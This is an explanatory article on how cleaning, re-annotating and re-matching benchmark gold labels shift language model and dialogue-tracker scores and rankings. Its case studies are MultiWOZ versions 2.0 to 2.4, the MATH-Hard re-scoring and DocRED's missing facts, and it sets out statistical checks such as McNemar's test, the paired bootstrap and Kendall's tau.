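# How cleaning and re-annotating benchmark labels changes language model scores, and how to check whether conclusions survive

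## How a benchmark score depends on its gold annotations

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each item has an input, such as a question, a document or a dialogue, and an answer that counts as correct. These answers are the benchmark's gold annotations, or the gold for short. A scoring program compares a system's outputs with the gold and summarizes the result as one number, which leaderboards use to rank systems.

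Gold annotations are seldom final. Maintainers run scripts over them, experts review them again, and both now use language models to help find suspect labels. Each released set of gold annotations is an annotation version, and two papers that report results on the same benchmark may well have used different versions. A new version can raise every system's score by a similar amount without changing the ranking, or it can put a different system first even though no system has changed.

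### How people make the gold

Usually several crowdworkers, contractors or specialists label the same items independently, following written guidelines. Where their labels differ, the project has to choose one, a step called adjudication. The final label may come from a majority vote, an expert who reads the item, or a default in the software. Some projects then check a sample and correct or drop what looks wrong before release. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) observe in *Same Output, Different Gold* that very few projects release the individual labels along with the final ones, so outsiders rarely see where the annotators disagreed.

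Readers of a dataset paper often cannot tell how disagreements between annotators were resolved. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those where adjudication applied, 34 percent reported a majority vote and 14 percent manual curation, while 46 percent did not make the method clear. Only 18 percent of the publications with human annotation estimated the error rate of their final labels, and those estimates averaged 8.27 percent, with a median of 6 percent.

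Even those figures are uncertain, because the typical project inspected just 200 items. Twelve errors in 200 items is 6 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 percent. When TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations, was created, its error rate was estimated at about 6.7 percent from 300 items. Researchers who later inspected every item found an error rate of 23.9 percent.

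### Accuracy, exact match and F1

Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. This definition is enough for multiple-choice questions, but free text also needs a rule for when an output counts as the same as a gold answer. Exact match requires the two strings to be equal, usually after light normalization. In the reading-comprehension benchmark *SQuAD* (2016), the scorer ignores punctuation and articles, and an output may match any of several gold answers. Exact match is still strict. *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering benchmark, reported that human testers lost credit for entering "0" where the gold answer was "zero".

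F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the output that is in the gold, recall is the share of the gold that is in the output, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*SQuAD* computes F1 over the words of each answer and averages it over questions. For tasks that involve listing items, such as every name in a document, benchmarks often pool the counts over the whole test set instead. With m matches, s system outputs and g gold entries, pooled F1 is 2m / (s + g). Adding a missing entry to the gold annotations therefore lowers the score of a system that did not find it, because g grows and m does not.

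### Four ways the gold changes

In an invented item, the passage reads, "Lena Holt left the Ostby clinic in May and now works at the Brandt Centre in Marn." The question is where Lena Holt works. The first annotator typed "Brandt Center", with the American spelling, and the second typed "Marn". The project's software keeps the first annotator's label when the two differ, so the released gold label is "Brandt Center". System A outputs "Brandt Centre" and system B outputs "Marn".

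Rule-based cleaning changes the gold annotations by a fixed procedure, without a fresh judgement of each item. For example, a script might replace "Center" with "Centre" throughout the benchmark. This takes little effort and is consistent, but it will also introduce errors in the names of institutions that use the American spelling.

Re-annotation means having people label some or all items again. For example, an expert might read a passage and decide that the full answer is "Brandt Centre in Marn". This can fix errors that no script would catch, but it also introduces the new annotator's idea of a complete answer.

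A new merging rule changes how the project combines the annotators' labels, but not the labels themselves. If the new rule accepts either annotator's answer, both "Brandt Center" and "Marn" count as correct.

The crudest way to deal with a flawed item is to remove it. For example, a reviewer might drop a question because "where" could ask for an employer or a town. The test set then has one fewer item, so each remaining item counts slightly more toward the score.

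| Change | Gold afterwards | A, exact match | A, F1 | B, exact match | B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brandt Center | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule-based cleaning | Brandt Centre | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-annotation | Brandt Centre in Marn | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 |
| New merging rule | Brandt Center or Marn | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Removal | (no item) | – | – | – | – |

On this item, A beats B after the cleaning but loses to B under the new merging rule, even though neither system's output changes. The comparison also depends on the metric, because neither system gets credit under exact match when scored against the expert's longer answer, but their F1 scores still differ.

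### Re-scoring, re-running and retraining

The table is a small example of re-scoring, in which the outputs stay fixed and only the gold annotations change. Kulshreshtha and colleagues re-scored outputs on a real benchmark in the same way, so any change in the score had to come from the annotations. Re-scoring requires only stored outputs and a second set of labels, so the systems don't have to be run again.

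Rerunning the systems on the new version is a weaker test of the labels than rescoring their old outputs. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci* that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. A before-and-after comparison then mixes the effect of the new labels with random variation. Rerunning is sometimes necessary, however. Corrections to text-to-SQL benchmarks, where systems turn questions into database queries, may change more than the gold query, as in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), and old outputs are of little use if the question has been edited.

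Retraining a system on corrected labels changes the system itself, so its new score reflects what it learned as well as how it was graded. That score may be what a developer wants to know, but it does not show whether the old ranking depended on the old labels.

### Why the gap depends only on discordant items

Suppose two systems, A and B, answer the same N items, and each answer is either right or wrong. Let *both* be the number of items that both get right, *only A* the number that A alone gets right, and *only B* the number that B alone gets right. Then:

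accuracy of A = (both + only A) / N

accuracy of B = (both + only B) / N

gap = (only A − only B) / N

Only the discordant items, those that one system gets right under the gold and the other gets wrong, contribute to the gap between two systems' scores. Items that both get right add equally to both scores, and items that both get wrong add to neither. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) assigns each item a difference of 1, −1 or 0, and the gap is the average of these differences. A worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has 20 items. Both methods solve 7, the new method alone solves 8, the old one alone solves 1, and neither solves the other 4. The gap is (8 − 1) / 20, or 35 percentage points.

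The same accuracy gap between two models can come from very different numbers of discordant items, which only one of the models gets right. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes two models with accuracies of 99.7 and 99.6 percent on 10,000 items. The discordant items might split 11 to 1 or 25 to 15. If each were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1 percent of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 25 to 15 about 15 percent of the time. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for comparing two models, uses this calculation and ignores all the other items.

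A label change can alter which items are discordant. In the next table, also invented, two systems classify ten product reviews. A gets six right and B gets five. Only A is right on two reviews and only B is right on one, so A leads by (2 − 1) / 10, or 10 percentage points.

| Item | Gold | System A | System B | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | both |
| 2 | negative | negative | negative | both |
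| 3 | neutral | neutral | neutral | both |
| 4 | positive | positive | positive | both |
| 5 | negative | negative | positive | only A |
| 6 | neutral | neutral | negative | only A |
| 7 | positive | neutral | positive | only B |
| 8 | negative | positive | positive | neither |
| 9 | neutral | positive | negative | neither |
| 10 | positive | negative | negative | neither |

Now change a single label, starting from this table each time:

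- If item 8 becomes positive, both systems gain a point. The score is 7 to 6 and the gap stays where it was.
- If item 9 becomes negative, only B gains, and the systems tie at 6.
- If item 5 becomes positive, A loses an item and B wins it. B now leads by 6 to 5.

So one changed label moves the gap by nothing, by 1/N or by 2/N. Items 8 and 9 look the same in the last column because both systems fail them. The systems gave the same answer on item 8, so no label could separate them there, but they gave different answers on item 9, so a corrected label could make one of them right. Label changes can therefore affect the gap only on items where the outputs differ, whether or not those items are discordant under the current gold.

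All of this also applies to scores that average over items, such as *SQuAD*'s F1, except that the difference on each item can be a fraction instead of 1 or −1. It does not hold exactly for pooled F1, because the denominator includes the number of gold annotations.

### The paired bootstrap and rank correlation

A confidence interval gives a range for the score or gap that a system would show on other items of the same kind. The bootstrap estimates this range by resampling. Each resample consists of N items drawn at random from the N in the test set, with repeats allowed. The middle 95 percent of the scores from perhaps 1,000 resamples form the interval. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, set out the method for language technology and tried it on 100 test sets of 300 sentences, where 97 of the intervals contained the score from the full 30,000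 sentences. To compare two systems, the paired bootstrap scores both on the same resample and records the difference each time. Pairing reduces the variance of the estimated gap because hard items tend to be hard for both systems, and that shared difficulty cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the reduction, which is half if the two models' scores vary equally from item to item and have a correlation of 0.5.

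Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, and a value of 1 means that they are identical. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the number of places each one moves. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, ranked five models before and after correcting an automatic judge's errors, and no model moved more than one place. Tau was 0.8 and Spearman's coefficient was 0.9, which are the values for one swap between neighbours. The leader stayed first, but a swap between first and second would have given the same values, so a high rank correlation does not guarantee that the leader is unchanged.

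Correcting labels can shift scores a lot while leaving the ranking of models mostly unchanged. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested models on a sample of 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark. Accepting corrected labels alongside the originals raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, but Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings was still 0.90.

### Why small error rates matter when leaders are close

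A few bad labels matter little when one system beats another by 20 points, but the margins at the top of many leaderboards are now much smaller. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks that each system passes or fails. Two systems tied for first at 79.2 percent, and the third scored 78.8 percent, a difference of two tasks. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks.

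If 6 percent of those tasks were graded wrongly, which is the median error rate Klie and colleagues found for text datasets, 30 tasks would be affected. Most of these errors might well affect the leading systems equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. But a small imbalance among the rest would be enough to outweigh a lead of two tasks, and errors that favour the way one system usually answers do not average out as random errors tend to.

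Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with 12,032 questions. The gaps between adjacent models ranged from 6.61 points down to 0.08, or about ten questions, and four of the nine gaps were too small for even a test of that size to detect reliably. That calculation covers only sampling noise, the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. It treats the gold labels as fixed, as does the paired bootstrap, which resamples questions together with their labels. Adding questions reduces sampling noise but does not remove any bias in the labels towards one system.

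A second test set from the same source may contain the same kinds of annotation errors. *SALUS* (2026), a paper about a tool for auditing text-to-SQL benchmarks, compared system rankings on the public and hidden halves of the BIRD benchmark. Pairs of systems that were too close to separate on the public half kept their order on the hidden half far more often than chance would predict. Real differences in ability could explain some of that agreement, but so could annotation errors common to both halves, which would favor the same systems on each.

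## MultiWOZ: scripts that clean the test labels of a dialogue benchmark

MultiWOZ is a collection of about 10,000 written conversations about visiting Cambridge. In each, one crowdworker plays a visitor who needs a hotel, a train or a table for dinner, and another plays the computer system that looks up information and makes bookings. Researchers have used MultiWOZ since 2018 to train and test dialogue systems. By 2021 it had five annotation versions, numbered 2.0 to 2.4, and several research groups were also running their own scripts to clean the test labels before scoring their systems.

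The crowdworker who played the system also wrote the labels, recording what the visitor wanted after each of the visitor's messages, partly through drop-down menus and partly by typing. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (Eric, Goel and colleagues, 2019) reports that some values in these labels were misspelled, put under the wrong heading, entered a turn or more too late, or left out.

### Joint goal accuracy

Dialogue state tracking is the task of producing this record automatically. After every user turn, a tracker gives a value for each slot, an attribute within a domain such as restaurants or trains. If the user asks for somewhere to eat in the middle of town, the tracker should output restaurant-area=centre. A slot that has not come up gets the value "none", and one on which the user has no preference gets "dontcare". Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented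 Dialogue*, count 30 slots in the five domains used for testing, with about 4,500 possible values.

The standard metric is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns on which all 30 values match the gold labels. A tracker with 29 correct values scores zero on that turn, the same as a tracker with none.

One bad label can also cause a tracker to be marked wrong on several turns, because the state carries over from each turn to the next. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks for Portuguese food, which version 2.1 labels "Portugese". Under exact matching, a tracker that spells the word correctly is marked wrong on that turn and on every later turn where the misspelled value remains in the gold state.

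This makes joint goal accuracy very sensitive to small error rates. STAR, the best of the eight trackers that Ye and colleagues tested, got 97.59 percent of individual slot values right on version 2.1. It averaged 0.72 wrong values per turn, and its joint goal accuracy was only 56.36 percent.

### Cleaning scripts that came with the trackers

*Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tracker called TRADE and released a script named fix_label with its code. The script is mostly a lookup table that changes labels such as "center" to "centre" and "guesthouse" to "guest house". Other rules substitute "none" for values that make no sense for their slot, such as "4" for whether a hotel should have internet. This rule-based cleaning changes the labels, but the scorer still compares strings as before. The creators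 of MultiWOZ recommended the script, and several later trackers used it.

*TripPy* (Heck, van Niekerk et al., 2020) presents a tracker that fills many slots by copying words from the conversation. If the user types "downtown", the tracker copies it, and exact matching marks it wrong because the gold value is "centre". The code that Heck released handles this with a map from gold values to equivalents, which has several hundred entries, some of them shown below.

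| Gold value | Outputs that also count as correct |
|---|---|
| centre | center, downtown |
| expensive | high end, upscale, fancy, nice, luxury and others |
| 1 | one, just me, alone and others |
| italian | pizza, pizzeria |
| museum | museums, gallery, galleries |
| modern american | american modern, american |
| pizza hut fenditton | pizza hut fen ditton, pizza express fen ditton |

For each slot, the scorer first compares the output with the gold value. If they differ, it looks up the gold value in the map and compares the output with each listed variant. The slot counts as wrong only if every comparison fails. The gold value stays the same, but more answers count as correct.

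Few people would object to "center" for "centre", but other entries are closer to judgements about meaning. A gallery is not always a museum, and Pizza Express and Pizza Hut are different chains. Each entry also applies in only one direction. The output "american" counts as correct when the gold value is "modern american", but not the reverse.

TripPy's code also uses a chain of regular expressions, which are patterns for finding and replacing text, to put times into a standard form. "5pm" becomes "5 pm", then "5:00 pm", then "05:00 pm", then "17:00". The last step handles only afternoon times, so "9am" ends up as "09:00 am" instead of "09:00". Another rule treats "free" and "yes" as the same answer for hotel parking and internet.

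According to a comment in the code, the program leaves the original test labels unmodified because changing them would make comparison difficult. But the function that rewrites times and turns "free" into "yes" has already processed them. A later copy of the file, Heinrich Heine University Duesseldorf's *dataset_multiwoz21.py*, adds a workaround for version 2.2, where a label can list several acceptable values. The workaround keeps only the first. Two groups could therefore both report results on MultiWOZ 2.2 while one accepts every listed answer and the other starts from only the first.

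### Cleaning inside versions 2.1 to 2.4

The official versions also contain a good deal of rule-based cleaning, usually combined with some human re-annotation.

For version 2.1, Eric and colleagues had annotators go through the conversations turn by turn and correct the mistakes they found. Scripts then canonicalized the values, rewriting them into the form used in the MultiWOZ databases. For instance, they changed the station "Bishop Stortford" to "Bishops Stortford" and converted all times to the 24-hour clock. In the training set, the number of different labels for a hotel's area fell from 24 to 7. The team also corrected misspellings in the conversations themselves, such as "camgridge and county folk museum". A program found 225 candidates by looking for words within two letter edits of a label. A manual check confirmed 67 of them as errors, and fixing these everywhere changed 146 messages.

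Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) objected in *MultiWOZ 2.2* that version 2.1 allowed only one correct value per slot and had no explicit rule for choosing it. A user might write "6pm" while the label was "18:00", or the other way round. Their string-matching program searched each conversation for other ways of writing the label and added them to a list, so that a tracker could output any of them. Together with their other fixes, this changed the state for 17.3 percent of user messages. Ye and colleagues later criticized the lists as incomplete and sometimes ambiguous, since "Peking", for example, could stand for both Peking University and the Peking restaurant.

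Han, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.3*, relied most heavily on automation. They first corrected a different layer of annotation, which records what each message does, such as recommending a restaurant. A language-understanding model trained on version 2.1 proposed labels for this layer, filters selected the credible ones, and regular expressions cleaned up the result. The team then transferred the corrected labels to the dialogue state, using a table to normalize values. The table changes "upscale" to "expensive", "boating" to "boat", and both "any" and "not really" to "dontcare".

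Ye and colleagues returned to version 2.1 and checked its validation and test sets themselves, twice, over a month. To limit the work, they checked only the new values in each turn, about 1.2 on average, and used a program to build the full state from them. Where a value appeared in more than one form, such as "concert hall" and "concerthall", they kept the most frequent. This makes the labels consistent, but the most frequent form may not be the one a user or a database would use.

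These teams sometimes disagreed about what a correct state is. Suppose a user asks for a museum, the system replies that the Broughton House Gallery is a museum in the centre, and the user asks for its phone number. Under Ye and colleagues' guidelines, attraction-area is "none", because the system volunteered the location. Han and colleagues wanted the state to include what a user implicitly accepts, and their rule carries over values the system gives when it offers only one item. Applied as written, this rule sets attraction-area to "centre". Both conventions are defensible, but a tracker that has learned one will be marked wrong on turns like this under the other.

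### SimpleTOD's table from 2020

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues built a tracker called SimpleTOD on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their results table for version 2.1 shows how each system's test labels were cleaned. SimpleTOD appears three times, while every other system appears once, under whatever cleaning its developers chose.

| System | Cleaning of the test labels | Joint goal accuracy |
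|---|---|---|
| SimpleTOD | further cleaning of missing and misspelled labels | 57.47 |
| SimpleTOD | TRADE script | 55.76 |
| SimpleTOD | none | 55.72 |
| TripPy | own normalization and map of equivalents | 55.3 |
| SST | TRADE script | 55.23 |
| DST-Picklist | TRADE script | 53.3 |
| DSTQA | TRADE script plus label variants | 51.17 |
| TRADE | TRADE script | 45.6 |

The TRADE script raises SimpleTOD's score here by only 0.04 points, or about three turns in a test set of roughly 7,400. One likely reason is that the makers of version 2.1 had already canonicalized most of the values the script targets.

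The further cleaning raises one system's score 1.75 points above its score on raw labels. That is about four times first-place SimpleTOD's 0.42-point lead over TripPy on raw labels, and 25 times TripPy's 0.07-point lead over third-place SST.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues were careful to base their claim to the best result on the uncleaned labels. They described the further cleaning as non-standard and did not put the 57.47 in bold. Their case for first place is also stronger than the difference of 0.42 suggests, because SimpleTOD was scored with strict matching, while TripPy was scored with the help of its map.

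The 57.47 is harder to interpret. The further cleaning adds labels that were missing although the conversation contained the information, and corrects some misspellings. Adding a missing label is a much bigger step than fixing a spelling, but the table doesn't separate their effects by giving a score with each rule applied alone. It also doesn't give the other trackers' scores on the same cleaned labels, and TripPy might have gained just as much. However, the search for bad labels began as an attempt to explain tracking errors, and a review that starts from one system's errors is more likely to find labels that wrongly lowered that system's score than labels that wrongly raised it.

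Even on the same version of MultiWOZ, different papers report different scores for the same system. Ye and colleagues give SimpleTOD 51.75 on version 2.1, almost four points below the score in the SimpleTOD paper. The lower score ranks it fourth instead of second among their eight systems on that version. For version 2.0, Han and colleagues quote published scores of 46.6 for the tracker SUMBT and 48.6 for the tracker TRADE, while Ye and colleagues give 48.81 and 48.62, which reverses the order of the two trackers.

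### How 2 percent of the values became 40 percent of the turns

Version 2.4 differs from version 2.1 in only 2.1 percent of the slot values in the validation and test sets, but the changes affect 39.74 percent of the turns in the test set.

Most of the difference comes from the number of slots. Each turn has 30 values, and changing any one of them changes the state. If the test set's changes had fallen at random, about 46 percent of turns would have had at least one. The real figure is a little lower because the changes cluster, with about 1.55 per affected turn. Some of that clustering, and much of the total, probably arises because each state carries over values from earlier turns. A correction to something the user said in the second turn also changes every later turn until the user changes their mind or the conversation ends.

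A tracker that reproduced the version 2.4 test labels perfectly would score about 60 percent under exact matching on version 2.1, because it would fail the 39.74 percent of turns on which the two versions differ.

Real trackers had already reached that level. Chiang and Yeh (2021), in *Improving Dialogue State Tracking by Joint Slot Modeling*, raised the best score on version 2.1 from 58.7 to 61.3. Their trackers extend TripPy, so a map of equivalents may have counted some turns as correct that exact matching would have marked wrong. But a trained tracker can also learn the annotators' habits. In one conversation a user wants a train leaving after 10:00, and the version 2.1 label is 10:15. Annotators made the same kind of adjustment in the training data, so a tracker can learn to add the 15 minutes. Its answer would then be marked correct on version 2.1 but wrong on version 2.4, where the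 label is 10:00. Some of the progress on version 2.1 above about 60 percent may therefore have come from predicting quirks in its labels.

The 40 percent of old test states that changed in version 2.4 were not necessarily all plainly wrong. Ye and colleagues asked five computer science students to compare the two versions on 50 test conversations. The students, who agreed with each other almost perfectly, preferred the new label on around 20 percent of turns and the old one on about 1 percent. This is good evidence that version 2.4 is an improvement, but it also suggests that perhaps half of the changed turns were not clear corrections to the students. Some changes may only have unified two acceptable spellings, and exact matching penalizes a tracker as heavily for a different spelling as for a real error.

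The few cases in which the students preferred the old label mostly involved the type of hotel. A user who wants "a hotel with 4 stars" may mean specifically a hotel or just any place to stay. Ye and colleagues decided based on the whole conversation, including what the user wrote later, while the students tended to consider only what came before.

### How the ranking changed

All eight trackers that Ye and colleagues tested scored higher on version 2.4 than on 2.1, but the gains ranged from 5.4 to 17.3 points.

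| Tracker | 2.1 | Rank | 2.4 | Rank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56.36 | 1 | 73.62 | 1 | 17.26 |
| TripPy | 55.18 | 2 | 64.75 | 3 | 9.57 |
| SAVN | 54.86 | 3 | 60.55 | 5 | 5.69 |
| SimpleTOD | 51.75 | 4 | 57.18 | 7 | 5.43 |
| SOM-DST | 51.24 | 5 | 66.78 | 2 | 15.54 |
| SUMBT | 49.01 | 6 | 61.86 | 4 | 12.85 |
| PIN | 48.40 | 7 | 58.92 | 6 | 10.52 |
| TRADE | 45.60 | 8 | 55.05 | 8 | 9.45 |

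Eight trackers form 28 pairs, 6 of which reverse order between versions 2.1 and 2.4. SOM-DST overtakes TripPy, SAVN and SimpleTOD; SUMBT overtakes SAVN and SimpleTOD; and PIN overtakes SimpleTOD. The other 22 pairs keep their order, so Kendall's tau is (22 − 6) / 28, or about 0.57. The top and bottom places stay the same, so looking only at them would miss how much the middle changed. For example, SimpleTOD went from half a point ahead of SOM-DST on version 2.1 to 9.6 points behind it on version 2.4.

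Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small gains. SAVN already had its own method for normalizing values, so it had less to gain from consistent labels. SimpleTOD generates each value word by word, while trackers such as TRADE can copy from the conversation, and copying helps more once the labels match what users wrote. Both explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the fact and the paper doesn't test them. TripPy also doesn't fit the first well, since it came with a large map of equivalent values and still gained 9.6 points.

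Earlier versions had disturbed the order much less.

| Comparison | Labels that changed | Trackers | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.1 | training, validation and test | 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 2.1 to 2.2 | training, validation and test | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 2.1 to 2.3 | training, validation and test | 8 | 1 of 28 |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | validation and test | 8 | 6 of 28 |

Cleaner labels can lower scores. In Eric and colleagues' comparison, all five trackers scored 2.2 to 4.2 points lower on version 2.1 than on version 2.0. The most common correction had been from "none" to "dontcare", a value the trackers had difficulty predicting. One tracker predicted "none" where the gold label was "dontcare" 331 times when trained on version 2.0, and 748 times when trained on version 2.1. The ranking of the five trackers stayed the same, but the gap between second and third place shrank from 2.13 points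 to 0.1.

Zang and colleagues found that scores changed little on version 2.2. TRADE fell from 46.0 to 45.4 percent, a baseline tracker fell from 43.4 to 42.0, and DS-DST rose from 51.2 to 51.7. On version 2.3, the eight trackers that Han and colleagues tested gained between 0.6 and 9.2 points, and only SUMBT and DSTQA swapped ranks. A customized preprocessing script then raised SUMBT from 52.9 to 54.54 on that version, a larger gain than some of the other trackers got from the new labels.

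None of these comparisons simply re-scores the same predictions against corrected test labels. Eric and colleagues and Han and colleagues trained trackers on the new versions. Zang and colleagues edited their training labels at almost the same rate as their test labels, so retraining may also have affected their comparison. Version 2.4 comes closest to isolating the effect of the test labels, because its training labels are identical to those of 2.1. But its validation labels changed, and developers normally use the validation set to choose which model checkpoint to keep.

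The table can't establish that trackers keep their order when they are retrained and change order when the training labels stay unchanged, because version 2.4 also changed far more test turns than version 2.2 did, and the sets of trackers differ. Versions 2.3 and 2.4 both started from version 2.1 and were meant to fix its errors, but the choice between them also affects how trackers rank. Five trackers appear in both comparisons. TripPy beats SOM-DST by 7.5 points on version 2.3 but loses to it by 2 on version 2.4. Three of the ten pairs among these trackers have opposite orders on the two versions, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.4.

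### Thirteen systems under one scoring script

MultiWOZ is also used to test how well systems reply to users, and the scoring scripts for that task differed even more. In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) scored 13 systems with one script. They obtained the original outputs or the trained model for most systems, and retrained two from public code.

The success rate is the share of conversations in which the system offers a suitable place or train and supplies everything the user asked for. Among the seven systems that handled the whole task, UBAR had reported the highest rate, 81.8 percent, and SOLOIST had reported 72.9. With the common script, SOLOIST scored 72.4 and UBAR 70.3. Nekvinda and Dušek attribute UBAR's high original numbers to its evaluation, which had used some of the gold data as input. The rate for DAMD, one of the two retrained systems, fell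 from 60.4 to 47.6. Some rates rose, including SFN's, which went from 72.1 to 82.3.

A second metric, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with one written by a person. Before computing it, researchers replace names, prices and other values with placeholders, so that naming a different restaurant does not lower the score. The 13 systems did this in five different ways. Among the test replies that contained a placeholder in at least one version, only 17.52 percent were the same in all five.

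This comparison is a true re-scoring. DAMD outscores AuGPT 16.9 to 16.5 on the references that DAMD's developers prepared, but AuGPT outscores DAMD 17.0 to 15.8 on those from its own developers. Most of the other systems also scored best on references in the style they had trained with, so a benchmark that lets each team prepare its own references gives every team a small advantage.

These results are for replies, not dialogue states, so they do not show how much TripPy's map or the TRADE script raised any tracker's score. That would be hard to find out for SimpleTOD, because Nekvinda and Dušek could not obtain working code, a trained model or the original predictions.

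### Matching mathematical answers in 2025

The trackers above date from 2021 or earlier, but rules for matching answers also affect the scores of newer language models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models with downloadable weights. One of its tests was MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult competition problems. The scorer expected each model to end with a set phrase giving the final answer, which it compared with the reference answer using algebra software. It marked some correct answers wrong because the models put them in a box instead of using the set phrase, or wrote them in notation the software could not read.

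In February 2025 Hugging Face switched to a more flexible matching program and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard without changing the gold answers, as it reported in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*. On average, models had 61 more problems marked correct, a gain of 4.66 points. As with MultiWOZ 2.4, the gains were very uneven, because they depended on how each model wrote its answers. Models in the DeepSeek family nearly tripled their scores, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking.

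## DocRED: logical rules, missing facts and a reversed ranking of methods

The gold labels in DocRED, a benchmark for extracting facts from Wikipedia articles, leave out most of the facts that the articles support. Logic alone can reveal some of the missing facts. For example, if the labels list A as the spouse of B, they should also list B as the spouse of A.

*DocRED* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2019) tests document-level relation extraction, which means listing the relations between the people, places and other entities in a whole text. Each fact is a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden). No single sentence in the source text states this fact, so a system has to combine a sentence that places Riddarhuset in Stockholm with another that describes Stockholm as Sweden's capital. At least 40.7 percent of the facts in DocRED require more than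 one sentence.

### Why the gold omits true facts

An average article in DocRED has 19.5 entities, which form about 360 ordered pairs. With 96 types of relation, that makes nearly 35,000 possible facts per article, far too many for a person to check. Yao and colleagues therefore gave annotators a shortlist of suggested facts for each article and asked them to delete the wrong ones and add any that were missing. About 20 suggestions per article came from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and about 8 came from relation-extraction models.

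DocRED's annotators added very little to the shortlist. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, had two experts label 96 of the articles from scratch, which took about half an hour per article. Combining the experts' labels with DocRED's gave 3,308 facts, compared with 1,214 in DocRED alone. The shortlist had supplied 1,167 of those 1,214, so the annotators had contributed only 47. Huang and colleagues blame the procedure, because annotators had to check the entities pair by pair to find missing facts, which is the work the shortlist was supposed to save.

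Huang and colleagues also scored five models against both sets of labels for these articles. ATLOP's F1 fell from 0.625 to 0.445. Its precision rose from 66.3 to 90.3 percent, so about seven in ten of the predictions that the old labels counted as wrong were true facts, but its recall halved from 59.1 to 29.5 percent. DocuNet dropped from first place to third. This change in ranking could easily be chance, since the top three models were within 0.010 of each other on the old labels and within 0.004 on the new ones.

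### The Re-DocRED revision

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, re-annotated 4,053 articles and released the result as Re-DocRED. They used extraction models to generate candidates for missing facts, which annotators checked in two rounds. The revision covers DocRED's training and development sets but not its test set, whose labels are not public. Tan and colleagues split the old development set into new development and test sets.

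The revision nearly tripled the number of labeled facts in the articles used for evaluation. *Relation as a Prior* (2025) reports an average of 12.3 facts per development article in DocRED and 34.6 in Re-DocRED. The average for training articles rose less, from 12.5 to 28.1, so a model trained on Re-DocRED still learns from sparser labels than those used to test it.

Some of the new facts came from scripts instead of annotators. Tan and colleagues added about 6.7 facts per evaluation article by applying rules to relations such as spouse, sibling and capital. One rule infers that an entity is located in a country if the "country" relation already links the two.

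### From 103 candidate rules to ten

*CONSISTRE* (Sun, 2026) measures how often the gold labels themselves violate logical rules. The candidate rules came from Wikidata, which lists "spouse" as a symmetric relation, for example.

| Kind of rule | Example | Candidates | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | A's spouse is B, so B's spouse is A | 3 | 2 |
| Inverse | A's father is B, so B's child is A | 20 | 7 |
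| Composed | A is in B and B is in C, so A is in C | 7 | 0 |
| Implied | A is the capital of B, so A is located in B | 73 | 1 |

Sun accepted a rule if it applied at least 20 times in the development set and the gold labels contained the implied fact at least half the time in both the development and training sets. Only ten rules passed. Applied to 998 development articles, they triggered 1,156 times, and in 211 cases the implied fact was missing from the gold labels. More than half of these 211 cases came from the rule that if A contains B, then B is located in A.

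Sun's closure-defect rate divides the number of missing facts that the rules imply by the number of facts in the gold. It is 1.71 percent for DocRED (about 210 missing facts for 12,275 in the gold) and 0.257 percent for Re-DocRED (about 89 for 34,631). Part of this drop comes from the larger denominator, but the number of missing facts also more than halved, even though there were many more facts for the rules to act on.

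Re-DocRED has 22,754 facts for these articles that DocRED lacks, so DocRED is less complete than a rate of 1.71 percent might suggest. The ten rules can be used to find a missing fact only if the gold labels already contain the fact that implies it. The rate therefore indicates that facts are missing but can't be used to estimate how many.

### How a correct repair counts as an error

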